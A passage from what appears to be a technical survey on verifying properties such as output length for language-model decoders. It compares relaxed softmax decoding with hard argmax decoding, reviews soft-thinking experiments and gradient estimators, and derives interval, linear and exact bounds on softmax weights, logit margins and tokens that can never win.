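The relaxed decoder's error at one step changes the logits at the next. If it moves each logit by at most s, the gap g between the top two logits shrinks by at most 2s, and the bound on the new error becomes (|V| − 1) exp(−(g − 2s)/T). A large gap therefore removes most of an earlier error, because the softmax pushes the weights back towards a one-hot vector, while a narrow gap amplifies it. With 50,000 tokens, T = 0.032 and a gap of 0.5, the bound is 0.008. A shift of 0.05 in the logits raises it to 0.19, and a shift of 0.1 raises it above 1, where it is useless. The hidden state also carries errors forward, and no softmax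 corrects them between steps.

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) bounds a similar accumulation of error across the layers of a transformer, where a softmax replaces a hard choice of which position to read. The error at each layer is at most a plus r times the error at the layer below, so after L layers it is at most L·a·rᴸ⁻¹ when r is at least 1. Lowering the temperature T increases r in proportion to 1/T but shrinks a in proportion to exp(−γ/T), where γ is the smallest gap. If γ is above zero, a eventually shrinks faster than rᴸ⁻¹ grows, so a low enough temperature makes the total error as small as desired.

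Lowering the temperature does not help when the top scores are tied, because the gap between them is zero. If n tokens tie for first place, they share the weight equally and none can have more than 1/n, as *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) notes. In *A Continuous Relaxation of Beam Search for End-to-end Training*, Goyal, Neubig and colleagues (2017) argue that exact ties are unlikely because the scores are real numbers, and they noticed no effect of ties on training.

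That argument is good enough for training but not for a proof, which has to cover every input in S. Let S be all pictures within δ of a given one, and suppose the hard decoder starts with *a* for one picture in S and with *b* for another. The first step's logits vary continuously along the line between the two pictures, so two tokens tie for first place somewhere on that line. Therefore, whenever the first token differs across such a set, the set contains inputs for which the relaxed decoder feeds back an even mixture.

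An even mixture can lead to an output that neither token would have produced. Change the toy model so that the logits at the next step are

z(*end*) = 0.5

z(*a*) = 11 − 10e

z(*b*) = 10e − 11

The logits of *end*, *a* and *b* are 0.5, 1 and −1 after *a*, where e = 1.0, and 0.5, −1 and 1 after *b*, where e = 1.2. The output continues in both cases. At the average, e = 1.1, the logits are 0.5, 0 and 0, and the output stops. The relaxed decoder would therefore satisfy a length limit here that the hard decoder violates whether it chooses *a* or *b*. This error occurs whenever the gap between the earlier logits of *a* and *b* is below about 1.1T, which is 0.11 at T = 0.1 and 0.011 at T = 0.01. Lowering the temperature narrows this range but never eliminates it.

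### What language models do with mixed embeddings

Recent experiments show how real models respond to such averages. In soft thinking, a large language model writes its intermediate reasoning in mixed embeddings and switches back to ordinary tokens for the answer. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Soft Thinking* to keep several lines of reasoning open, so they used mixtures on purpose and at moderate temperatures. They justify it as a linear approximation, in which the network's output for the average embedding replaces the average of its outputs over all tokens. The altered toy model shows how this approximation can fail when the next step also involves a choice.

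Zhang and colleagues reported higher accuracy without retraining. QwQ-32B's average over four benchmarks rose from 83.84% to 86.32%. They warned that models are not trained on such inputs and can start repeating themselves. They also added a rule that ends the reasoning after several confident steps in a row.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, did not find the same benefit. These are their average scores over eight benchmarks:

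| Model | Greedy | Sampled | Soft thinking | Soft thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

They traced the poor results to the models' tendency to follow the top token in the mixture. Over nearly a million steps, the prediction after a mixed embedding was usually almost identical to the one after its top token alone, and very different from the one after the second token. When they fixed the weights at 0.6 and 0.4, both tokens were detectable in the first two or three layers, but the first increasingly dominated in later layers.

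In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) replaced single mixtures with their top token. The internal vectors barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in QwQ-32B. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those mixtures were already close to a single token. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about that of a 96-to-4 split between two tokens, compared with 0.69 for an even split.

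Backour (2026) tested near-ties more directly in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* by choosing the mixture weights himself. He blended three words for things of different colours, for example half "blood" and a quarter each of "grass" and "sky", and asked the model for the colour. Averaged over several word triples and phrasings, the answer was 99.5% red. He also blended pairs of words and scored how evenly the model's final hidden state moved from one word to the other as the weights changed, with 1 for a perfectly even path and 0 for a jump at the halfway point. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.632 and the largest, with 27 billion, scored 0.130. The same networks with random parameters scored 0.818 and 0.611, so most of the effect comes from training.

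Models don't always treat a mixture of token embeddings as one of the tokens in it. According to *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), models treat a point between the embeddings of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and their answer to whether it meows depends on where the point lies. When they are asked to repeat a word halfway between "apples" and "bananas", their output doesn't clearly favor any third word.

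The collapse partly helps the relaxed decoder, because if the network itself follows the larger component, it will more often do what the hard decoder does. But a steep transition inside the network has replaced the jump in the decoder, and steep transitions probably cause the same kind of trouble, with gradients that vanish on either side and bounds that widen across them.

Backour also studied what happens when a mixture goes through the loop again and again. Let u be the weight on one token minus the weight on the other, so that 0 is an even split. If the logits themselves mix linearly and neither token has an overall advantage, then

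uₜ₊₁ = tanh(L uₜ / 2)

where the coupling L measures how differently the two tokens influence the next choice. Near u = 0, each step multiplies u by L/2. Above L = 2, a small lead grows, and at L = 4 it settles at a split of about 98 to 2. Below 2 the lead fades, and a 70/30 mixture becomes indistinguishable from a 30/70 one. In the two models he measured, the coupling was mostly above 2. Dividing the logits by T also divides L by T, so at T = 0.1 the coupling is ten times as large, and a relaxed decoder should leave a near-tie after a step or two. Those steps can still change the output, as in the toy model.

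Some newer methods keep a real token in the input to limit the damage. *CoTS* (2026) blends the mixture with the embedding of the token that the model sampled, while *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) blends it with the correct token, and only during training. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained models on noisy mixtures and tested them with both mixed and ordinary tokens. Ordinary tokens generally worked best in testing, even for models trained on mixtures. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with mixtures on the GSM8K maths problems solved 44.7% of a harder set with greedy decoding, about as many as before training. Training with ordinary tokens cut its score to 20.2%. These results support training with a relaxed decoder and deploying the hard one, at least for accuracy.

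Butt and colleagues point out that the chain of reasoning is "a deterministic and differentiable function of the prompt", but backpropagating through all of it would have taken too much memory, so they used reinforcement learning instead. An earlier method that did backpropagate through every continuous step managed only six steps.

### Other ways to get a gradient

The relaxed decoder has several alternatives, which differ in what they compute on the way forward and on the way back:

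| Method | Forward | Backward | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed greedy decoder | Weighted average of embeddings | Exact gradient of the forward calculation | Yes |
| Gumbel-softmax | Weighted average after adding random noise to the logits | Exact gradient for that draw of the noise | No |
| Straight-through estimator | One real token | Gradient of a smooth substitute | Only if the token is the argmax |
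| Score-function estimator | Sampled real tokens | Cost times the gradient of the tokens' log probability | No |
| Relaxed beam search | Several weighted averages in parallel | Exact gradient of the forward calculation | Yes |

Gumbel-softmax is designed for models that sample. Adding independent noise, −log(−log(uniform random number)), to each logit and taking the argmax gives an exact random draw from the model's distribution. Jang, Gu and Poole replaced that argmax with a softmax at temperature T, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh independently did the same. Gumbel-softmax without the noise is the relaxed decoder. *The Concrete Distribution* explains that the gradients of Gumbel-softmax are correct on average for the smoothed objective but biased for the original discrete one.

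A score-function estimator avoids that bias. It runs the model on sampled tokens, measures a loss such as the output length, and makes the sampled tokens less likely in proportion to the loss. The loss does not have to be differentiable, but the gradient estimates are noisy, which slows learning. Jang and colleagues compared the methods on a network that uses discrete choices to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit. The loss was 73.1 with the score-function estimator, 61.8 with a straight-through estimator and 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax, where lower is better.

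The straight-through estimator uses the hard choice going forward and pretends going back that it was something smooth. In its original form, which *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, the backward pass treats a hard threshold as if it were the identity function. For token choices, software can compute

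dₜ + pₜ − constant(pₜ)

where constant(pₜ) is a copy of pₜ that the software does not differentiate. The value is exactly the one-hot vector, and the gradient is that of the softmax. *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) uses this inside a translation decoder, with Gumbel noise added.

The forward calculation then never contains a mixture, but the gradient can still mislead. In the altered toy model, the end token trails by 0.5 after both *a* and *b*. At e = 1.0, its margin rises steeply with e, so the straight-through gradient indicates that raising the logit of *b* would help make the output stop. But when *b* is chosen, the end token still trails by 0.5. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients* points out that even the sign of the estimate is guaranteed to be correct only for a single layer. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation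 with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) nevertheless found such gradients effective in simulations of discrete random events.

Beam search keeps the k best partial outputs at each step instead of one. To relax it, Goyal and colleagues find the i-th highest score, square its difference from every score, and apply a low-temperature softmax to the negative squares. The resulting weights concentrate on the i-th best candidate and give a soft record of which earlier partial output it extends. Training takes about k times as long as usual. Squaring makes near-ties harder to separate, because it shrinks a gap of 0.5 to 0.25.

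The random methods have a basic disadvantage for verification because Gumbel noise has no upper limit. For some draws any token can come first, so no useful bound holds for every draw. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) lists the lack of randomness in plain soft thinking as an obstacle to reinforcement learning, because the model explores few alternatives, but this lack of randomness helps a verifier. The straight-through decoder is deterministic when it uses the argmax, but its forward calculation is the hard decoder's, so its bounds jump in the same way. That leaves the relaxed greedy decoder and relaxed beam search, which use only continuous operations that interval bounds can pass through. The greedy version is simpler and corresponds to the decoder in the length specification. The softmax is its only operation that the usual interval rules do not already cover.

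## Bounding the softmax through monotonicity

We still need an interval rule for the softmax, and it follows from monotonicity. Each softmax weight rises with its own logit and falls as any other logit rises. Over a box of logits (one interval per token), the weight is therefore largest when its own logit is at its upper bound and all others are at their lower bounds, and smallest at the opposite corner.

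### Endpoints for a single weight

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(zₜ(v)/T) gives

pₜ(v) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp((zₜ(u) − zₜ(v))/T)), summed over all u other than v

Raising zₜ(v) makes every term of the sum smaller, so the weight grows. Raising any other logit makes one term larger, so the weight shrinks.

A token's weight is therefore smallest when its own logit is at its lower bound and every rival's is at its upper bound, and largest in the opposite case:

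L(pₜ(v)) = exp(L(zₜ(v))/T) / (exp(L(zₜ(v))/T) + Σ exp(U(zₜ(u))/T))

U(pₜ(v)) = exp(U(zₜ(v))/T) / (exp(U(zₜ(v))/T) + Σ exp(L(zₜ(u))/T))

where both sums run over all u other than v. A program can add up the exponentials of all the lower bounds once and those of all the upper bounds once, and then swap a single term for each token, so the cost grows only in proportion to the vocabulary.

In the toy step, the logits lie in [1.0, 1.4] for *a*, [0.8, 1.2] for *b* and [−1.0, −0.6] for *end*. At T = 1, the weight of *a* ranges from 0.413, at the logits 1.0, 1.2 and −0.6, to 0.610, at 1.4, 0.8 and −1.0. The formulas give weights in [0.326, 0.518] for *b* and [0.048, 0.100] for *end*.

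Each interval is exact on its own, because its endpoints are reached at corners of the box, but the three intervals together are not exact because different weights reach their extremes at different corners. For example, the weight of *a* is largest when the logit of *b* is 0.8, while the weight of *b* is largest when that logit is 1.2. The three upper endpoints add up to 1.23 and the three lower ones to 0.79, although real softmax weights always add up to 1.

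The box can also contain logits that no input produces. Since the softmax depends only on differences between logits, *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes the endpoints in terms of bounds on those differences, which a verifier can sometimes compute more tightly. Suppose the verifier has proved that the logit of *a* is always 0.1 to 0.3 higher than that of *b*. At T = 0.1, the weight of *a* then lies in [0.731, 0.953], whereas the separate logit intervals give [0.119, 0.998].

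### Mixed monotonicity

The same reasoning applies to any function that we can split into a rising and a falling part. Yang, Mickelin and Ozay (2018), in *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity*, call a function f mixed monotone if there is a function g of two arguments such that

- g(x, x) = f(x)
- g(x, y) never falls when x rises
- g(x, y) never rises when y rises

If x lies between L and U in every coordinate, then

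g(L, U) ≤ g(x, U) ≤ g(x, x) = f(x)

and the mirror image of this argument gives f(x) ≤ g(U, L). For a softmax weight, g takes the token's own logit from its first argument and the rivals' logits from its second, which yields the two endpoint formulas. *Mixed Monotonic Programming for Fast Global Optimization* (2019) uses the same two-argument functions to find the global optimum of a function, and control theorists use them to bound how a system evolves, an idea that also helps with recurrent networks over long outputs.

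A function can have several such g, and some give poor bounds. Yang and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 1, for which both g(x, y) = 1 and g(x, y) = x/y qualify. If x lies in [1, 2], the first gives exactly 1 and the second gives [0.5, 2]. They show that every differentiable function with bounded derivatives is mixed monotone, so this property alone doesn't guarantee tight bounds. The bounds are exact when each partial derivative keeps its sign over the box. Where a derivative changes sign, their construction adds linear terms to compensate, which loosens the bounds.

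Softmax weights meet the sign condition, but the average embedding that the relaxed decoder feeds back does not. Raising the logit of *a* moves the average towards the embedding of *a*, 1.0, so the average rises if it is below 1.0 and falls if it is above. Both cases occur in the toy box at T = 1.

### How temperature changes the bounds

Applying the usual rule for a weighted sum to the separate weight intervals gives bounds on the average. The table compares the toy step, where the argmax can be either *a* or *b*, with a variant in which the logit of *a* lies in [2.0, 2.4], so the argmax is always *a*.

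| | Open, T = 1 | Open, T = 0.1 | Settled, T = 1 | Settled, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of *a* | [0.413, 0.610] | [0.119, 0.998] | [0.656, 0.810] | [0.9997, 1.0000] |
| Weight of *b* | [0.326, 0.518] | [0.002, 0.881] | [0.161, 0.300] | [0.0000, 0.0003] |
| Embedding fed back | [0.80, 1.23] | [0.12, 2.05] | [0.85, 1.17] | [0.9997, 1.0004] |

Lowering the temperature widens the bounds on the open decision nearly fivefold and shrinks those on the settled one almost to zero. Dividing the logits by a smaller T magnifies both the gaps between them and the uncertainty about them. Magnifying a gap that is certain to favour one token pushes every possible weight vector towards the same one-hot vector, whereas magnifying a gap whose sign is uncertain drives the possible weights apart.

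Cooling can widen the intervals for a settled decision before narrowing them. At very high temperatures all weights are close to 1/3, so the intervals are narrow but uninformative. For the settled *a*, the width rises from 0.10 at T = 2 to a peak of about 0.16 near T = 0.8, then shrinks towards zero as T falls further.

As T falls to 0, the endpoints tend to the interval rule for the one-hot vector, except when the bounds being compared are exactly equal. If we divide the numerator and denominator of the lower endpoint by the token's own term, each rival contributes exp((U(zₜ(u)) − L(zₜ(v)))/T) to the denominator. If L(zₜ(v)) is above every rival's upper bound, these contributions all vanish and the endpoint tends to 1. If it is below any rival's upper bound, that rival's contribution grows without limit and the endpoint tends to 0. The upper endpoint works the same way with the bounds exchanged.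 If L(zₜ(v)) equals the largest upper bound among the rivals and n rivals share that bound, the lower endpoint tends to 1/(n + 1), whereas the one-hot rule gives 0.

Lowering the temperature makes the relaxed decoder resemble the hard one more closely, but its bounds on open decisions also become nearly as loose as the hard decoder's. At moderate temperatures, the relaxation still provides a useful gradient. In the open toy step at T = 0.1, the upper bound on the weight of *b* has a derivative of 1.05 with respect to the upper bound on its logit, so training gets a signal to lower the logit bound. At T = 0.01 the derivative is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is hardly more useful than the zero derivative of an argmax.

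### Using the fact that the weights sum to 1

Much of the width in the table comes from combinations of weights that don't add up to 1. A small change to the formula removes most of it. For any constant r,

Σ pₜ(v) E(v) = r + Σ pₜ(v) (E(v) − r)

because the weights multiplying r sum to 1. With r = 1.0, the embedding of *a*, the average in the toy step becomes

eₜ₊₁ = 1.0 + 0.2 pₜ(*b*) − 1.0 pₜ(*end*)

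The uncertain weight of *a* no longer appears. At T = 1, the average lies between 1.0 + 0.2 · 0.326 − 0.100 = 0.965 and 1.0 + 0.2 · 0.518 − 0.048 = 1.056. This interval is less than a quarter as wide as the one from the separate weights.

We can find the best bound that the weight intervals and the sum allow by solving a small optimisation problem. For the minimum, we start every weight at its lower endpoint. We then give the remaining weight to the token with the smallest embedding value until it reaches its upper endpoint, then to the next smallest, and so on until the total is 1. This is optimal because moving weight from a token with a larger value to one with a smaller value always lowers the average. The maximum uses the reverse order. In the toy step at T = 1, the lower endpoints leave 0.214 to distribute. For the minimum, *end* receives 0.052 and *a* the other 0.162, which again gives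 0.965.

The two methods agree because the best r is the value of the token at which the remaining weight runs out, and here that token is *a* for both ends of the interval. For real embeddings, a program must repeat the procedure for every coordinate, but it can sort the tokens in advance because the embedding table is fixed after training.

### The exact range of the average

Weights that sum to 1 and lie in their intervals may still not come from any logits in the box. The minimum of 0.965 occurs when *end* has its largest weight, 0.100, and *a* has weight 0.574. But *end* reaches 0.100 only when the logits of *a* and *b* are at their lower bounds, and *a* then has weight 0.495.

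*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the average's exact range over the box of logits. With y(v) = exp(zₜ(v)/T), the average is Σ E(v)y(v) / Σ y(v). As a function of one y(v), with the others fixed, this has the form (E(v)y + A)/(y + D), whose derivative is (E(v)D − A)/(y + D)². The numerator does not contain y, so the derivative's sign is constant and an end of the interval is always optimal. Repeating this for each token shows that the minimum lies at a corner of the box, but not which of the 2ⁿ corners for n tokens.

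Let ρ be the minimum average. At the corner that attains it, tokens with embedding values below ρ have their logits at the upper bound, since more weight on them lowers the average, and tokens with values above ρ have theirs at the lower bound. We can therefore sort the tokens by embedding value and try only the n + 1 possible dividing points between the two groups. The toy step at T = 1 has four candidates, with averages of 1.015, 0.981, 0.985 and 1.015. The second is the minimum, where only the logit for *end* is at its upper bound.

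The next table shows whether each method can prove that the output stops at the step after the toy step. Each margin is the end token's smallest possible lead over *a* at that step, computed from separate intervals for the end token's logit, e + 0.1, and the logit of *a*, 2e − 1.2. A positive margin means that the proof succeeds.

| How the verifier bounds the average | Range at T = 1 | Margin at T = 1 | Range at T = 0.1 | Margin at T = 0.1 |
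|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight separately | [0.804, 1.232] | −0.36 | [0.122, 2.054] | −2.69 |
| Weights that sum to 1 | [0.965, 1.056] | 0.15 | [1.000, 1.176] | −0.05 |
| Exact range over the logit box | [0.981, 1.046] | 0.19 | [1.000, 1.176] | −0.05 |

At T = 0.1, *end* has almost no weight, which effectively leaves two tokens, so the second and third methods give nearly the same bounds. As T falls further, both bounds approach [1.0, 1.2], the hull of the two candidate embeddings. The proof succeeds at T = 1, but only for the relaxed decoder, because the exact range at that temperature excludes 1.2, the value that the hard decoder feeds back after choosing *b*.

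Rezazadeh and Davoodi also proved that no sound method can give tighter bounds if it knows only the coefficients and a separate interval for each logit. They developed the result for attention, where the softmax averages vectors that vary with the input, so a verifier must first replace those vectors with worst-case values, which loses precision. The relaxed decoder avoids this loss because it averages fixed embeddings. The verifier still loses some precision if it bounds each coordinate of the embedding separately, because different coordinates can reach their extremes at different corners of the logit box.

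Adding the exact solver to CROWN, a widely used verifier that carries linear bounds backward through a network, increased the share of correctly classified images that could be proved robust. For small attention models that tell handwritten zeros from ones, the share proved robust to pixel changes of up to 0.03 rose from 20.3% to 77.8% with 16 patches per image, and from 46.5% to 92.5% with 49. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, it rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. In several small tests, the solver also certified more cases than alpha-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of its linear bounds, but it certified fewer in one with a residual connection (33.7% against 41.0%).

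The results for longer averages are less encouraging. On synthetic problems, the exact solver certified 18.0% of cases when the softmax had 4 inputs, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. It still gave the best bounds of the methods tested, so the logit intervals themselves carried too little information at that size. A decoder's softmax has tens of thousands of inputs, although many of them may have logits too low to matter.

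### Linear and convex bounds

An interval for a weight omits how the weight depends on the input. The verifier may need this information to cancel errors in later layers, as in the earlier example where a quantity minus itself should have been zero. A linear bound keeps some of it by placing the weight between two linear functions of the logits, which the verifier can express in terms of the input.

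Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier of this kind for transformers. They split the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, and bounded each part with straight lines. The exponential curves upward, for example, so the chord between two of its points lies above it and any tangent lies below it. They then measured how far the embedding of one word in a restaurant or business review could move without any possible change in the predicted sentiment:

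| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Smallest change found that alters the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

These are averages over ten reviews, with distances in the Euclidean norm. The interval bounds were practically useless, but the softmax was only partly responsible, because attention also multiplies uncertain quantities together. The models also had not undergone verified training, which can make interval bounds much tighter.

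*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise variables, so two quantities that depend on the same variable remain linked. The paper's method, DeepT, certified radii on average 28 times as large as the previous best method's. According to Wei and colleagues, DeepT, unlike the method of Shi and colleagues, explicitly requires the softmax weights to sum to 1.

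Wei and colleagues replaced the straight lines with curves. Their lower bound keeps the softmax's numerator and changes only the denominator:

pₜ(v) ≥ exp(zₜ(v)/T) / Σ cᵤ(zₜ(u)), summed over all u in V

Here cᵤ is the chord of exp(z/T) over the interval for the logit of u. The chord lies above the curve, so the denominator is too large and the lower bound is sound. The upper bound comes from taking the logarithm of the weight, which is a concave function of the logits, and using a chord to convert it back. At the centre of the toy box with T = 1, the true weight of *a* is 0.512, and these bounds place it between 0.502 and 0.521. The corner formulas give 0.413 and 0.610 everywhere in the box. Over the whole box, however, the curved bounds cannot narrow the range of a single weight, because the corner formulas are already exact.

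Wei and colleagues proved that this upper bound is always at least as tight as the earlier linear one, and proved the same for the lower bound when the softmax has two inputs. A linear bound can be looser than a constant one. In one set of simulations with small weights, the linear upper bound had an average error at least ten times that of the constant corner bound. The curved bounds require a convex solver, which took about 92 seconds per image on an ensemble of digit classifiers, compared with 11 seconds for the linear version. For attention networks, Wei and colleagues therefore used tangent planes to the curved bounds. On a medium-sized digit classifier with the largest pixel changes they tested, the share of images certified rose from 11.0% to 46.0%. On a transformer for film reviews, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points.

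*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) again uses monotonicity. It anchors a linear bound at the corner where the softmax weight is smallest or largest, with a separate slope for each logit, without splitting the softmax into parts. The certified radii were up to 3.24 times as large as with the method of Shi and colleagues, at similar speed, but the gain was below 10% for three-layer models of film reviews. A zonotope version clearly outperformed DeepT on 12-layer models but did worse in some tests on six-layer models.

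It is unclear how DeepT compares with the method of Shi and colleagues. The *GaLileo* paper describes DeepT as more precise but slower, while *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as more efficient but no better at verification. These descriptions may refer to different versions of Shi and colleagues' method, since they also tested a slower variant with tighter bounds.

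Recent work also addresses the rest of the attention calculation. Huang, Wei and colleagues tune the bounds on products of uncertain quantities to suit each property, and verified 85% of the cases that existing methods could not. They regard better softmax bounds as complementary to their method. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also refines the bounds on these products. Such methods would help keep the logit intervals narrow before they reach the decoder's softmax.

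Other new methods preserve more of the dependencies between softmax weights. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the weights as polynomials in shared variables and bounds the difference between two weights without treating them as independent. Its claim that no earlier method handled softmax soundly over whole sets seems to overlook DeepT. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds constraints to polynomial zonotopes to tighten conservative softmax bounds at key points. Its synthetic tests include a two-layer transformer with only 1,218 parameters.

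## Checking the real decoder's decisions exactly

A property proved for the relaxed decoder can fail for the hard one. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with logits 1 and 0 and embeddings 1 and 0, and the specification requires the next input to be at most 0.8. At T = 1 the softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.731, so the relaxed decoder feeds back 0.731 and satisfies the specification. The hard decoder picks the first token, feeds back 1 and violates it.

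Lowering T to 0.5 raises the relaxed value to 0.881, which exposes the violation, but the two decoders would disagree again if the limit were 0.9. The relaxed value stays below 1 at every positive temperature, so there is always some limit that only the relaxed decoder meets. The relaxed decoder can also fail a requirement that the hard decoder satisfies, as it would at T = 1 if the requirement were "at least 0.8".

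### Reading the choice from the logits

A verifier can determine the hard decoder's choice directly from the logits, without computing the softmax. All the softmax weights at a step have the same denominator, and the exponential function is always increasing, so pₜ(v) > pₜ(u) exactly when zₜ(v) > zₜ(u), at any temperature.

If the margin mₜ(v) of token v at step t has a positive lower bound L(mₜ(v)), the hard decoder picks v for every input in S, and the next embedding is exactly E(v). This conclusion involves no approximation or temperature.

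With a separate interval for each logit, the bound is

L(mₜ(v)) = L(zₜ(v)) − max U(zₜ(u)), over all u other than v

This is the true minimum over the box of logits, reached at the corner where v's logit is lowest and all the others are highest. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses the same corner to bound a classifier's accuracy, which rises with the correct logit and falls with the others.

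Order preservation holds only within one step. After the first step, the relaxed decoder's logits depend on the mixture it fed back, so they may be ordered differently from the hard decoder's. The check therefore has to compute bounds for the hard decoder from the start. It feeds back E(v) after a settled decision and a set containing every candidate's embedding, such as their hull, after an open one.

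### What "exact" covers

The margin test is exact for a given box of logits. If the smallest margin in the box is positive, v wins everywhere in it, and if it is negative, v loses somewhere in it. But a loose box also contains logits that no input in S produces, and v may lose only at those, so a negative result does not prove that a counterexample exists.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that this gap disappears if the intervals for the logit differences are as tight as possible. A continuous classifier then picks the same class for every input in the set if and only if all these intervals have the right sign. Finding such intervals means solving the verification problem itself, which is NP-complete, as Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) note in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. A decoder may not meet the continuity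 condition, because its logits can jump after an open choice. A margin can then come arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it, so even the tightest lower bound is 0 although the token always wins.

Boxes tend to get looser with every step. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a small recurrent network as an example. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and each step computes

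y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + previous z)

Since y₂ is never smaller than y₁, z starts at 0 and stays there. Interval bounds don't capture the connection between y₁ and y₂, so they allow z to reach 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. They can prove that z is at most 2 after two steps but not after three. An exact mixed-integer method can prove this in both cases, and Hosseini and colleagues make it faster by first using the bounds to find which ReLUs are always on or always off.

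### Bounding the difference of two logits

Subtracting the logits before bounding them removes some of the looseness that the last layer adds. Suppose a number h in [0, 1] enters the last layer, the end token's logit is 2h + 0.5, and its only rival's logit is 2h. The end token always leads by 0.5. Bounding the logits separately gives the intervals [0.5, 2.5] and [0, 2], so the lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which combines the end token's logit at h = 0 with the rival's at h = 1. If we subtract the logits first, h cancels and the lower bound is 0.5.

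In general, the last layer computes z(v) = w(v)·h + c(v), where h is now a vector, w(v) is the token's row of weights and c(v) is a constant. The difference of two logits is then

z(v) − z(u) = (w(v) − w(u))·h + c(v) − c(u)

and the usual affine rule applies to the row w(v) − w(u). Gowal and colleagues used this in verified training, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) presents lower bounds on logit differences as the purpose of interval bound propagation.

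The gain depends on how similar the two rows are. Let rᵢ be half the width of the interval for coordinate i of h. Both methods start from the logit difference at the midpoint of the box. Separate bounds subtract Σ (|wᵢ(v)| + |wᵢ(u)|) rᵢ from it, while the combined bound subtracts Σ |wᵢ(v) − wᵢ(u)| rᵢ, which is never larger. The combined bound helps most when the rows are nearly equal, and doesn't help when they have opposite signs in every coordinate.

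Comparing one token with all its rivals takes a matrix about the size of the output layer. Comparing every pair in a vocabulary of 50,000 would require 1.25 billion differences, so it makes sense to first use the separate logit intervals to find the candidate set, then compare only those tokens.

Comparing a token with one rival at a time is enough to prove that it always wins, but may not be enough to prove that it never wins. Suppose h lies in [−1, 1], the logits of *a* and *b* are h and −h, and a third token's logit is always −0.1. The third token beats *a* only when h is below −0.1 and beats *b* only when h is above 0.1, so it never wins. But neither *a* nor *b* beats it for every h, so pairwise comparisons leave it in the candidate set.

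### Tokens that can never win

Some trained models contain tokens that cannot win for any h. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, explain how this happens when the vocabulary is much larger than the number of coordinates of h. If the layer has no constants c(v), a token can never win when its row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, because for every h some other token's logit is at least as high.

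They also give an exact test. Token v can win if some h satisfies

(w(u) − w(v))·h + c(u) − c(v) < 0 for every other token u

and a linear program can determine whether such an h exists. This was slow for more than 1,000 tokens, so they first searched for a winning h. The search starts at h = w(v), and whenever another token wins, it reflects h across the boundary where that token and v tie. It succeeded for nearly all tokens, and the linear program settled the rest. Of 150 models, 13 had tokens that could never win. All 13 were translation models from the same collection, and most of the tokens were single characters or noise.

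*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the small number of coordinates does not in theory restrict which token can score highest. With a well-chosen output layer, every token can score highest. Even two coordinates are enough if the layer's rows are evenly spaced around a circle. This is compatible with the result from Grivas and colleagues, who tested the layers that training had produced.

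A verifier can use the same linear program with h restricted to its current bounds. In the three-token example, this removes the third token from the candidate set and may narrow the hull of the next embedding. If a token can't be the argmax for any h, the verifier can skip further checks on it, whatever the specification.

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, can create more of these tokens. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, found none in Llama-3.2-1B at full precision but between 160 and 284 at 8 bits, depending on the rounding scheme. Most were reserved tokens that ordinary text does not need. GPT-2 lost none at 8 or 4 bits but lost 175 with one 3-bit scheme, including tokens for single digits. Tokens were usually lost because rounding had made two rows identical.

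Two tokens with identical rows always tie. Pappalardo counts both as unable to win, but notes that a decoder breaking ties by position in the vocabulary could still pick one of them. A verifier for that decoder must keep that token as a candidate.

Any proof must also use the deployed model's weights. Quantizing Qwen2.5-0.5B to a common 4-bit format changed 29.4% of its greedy choices on 500 documents, even though the format keeps the output layer at higher precision.

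### Scores for temporal formulas

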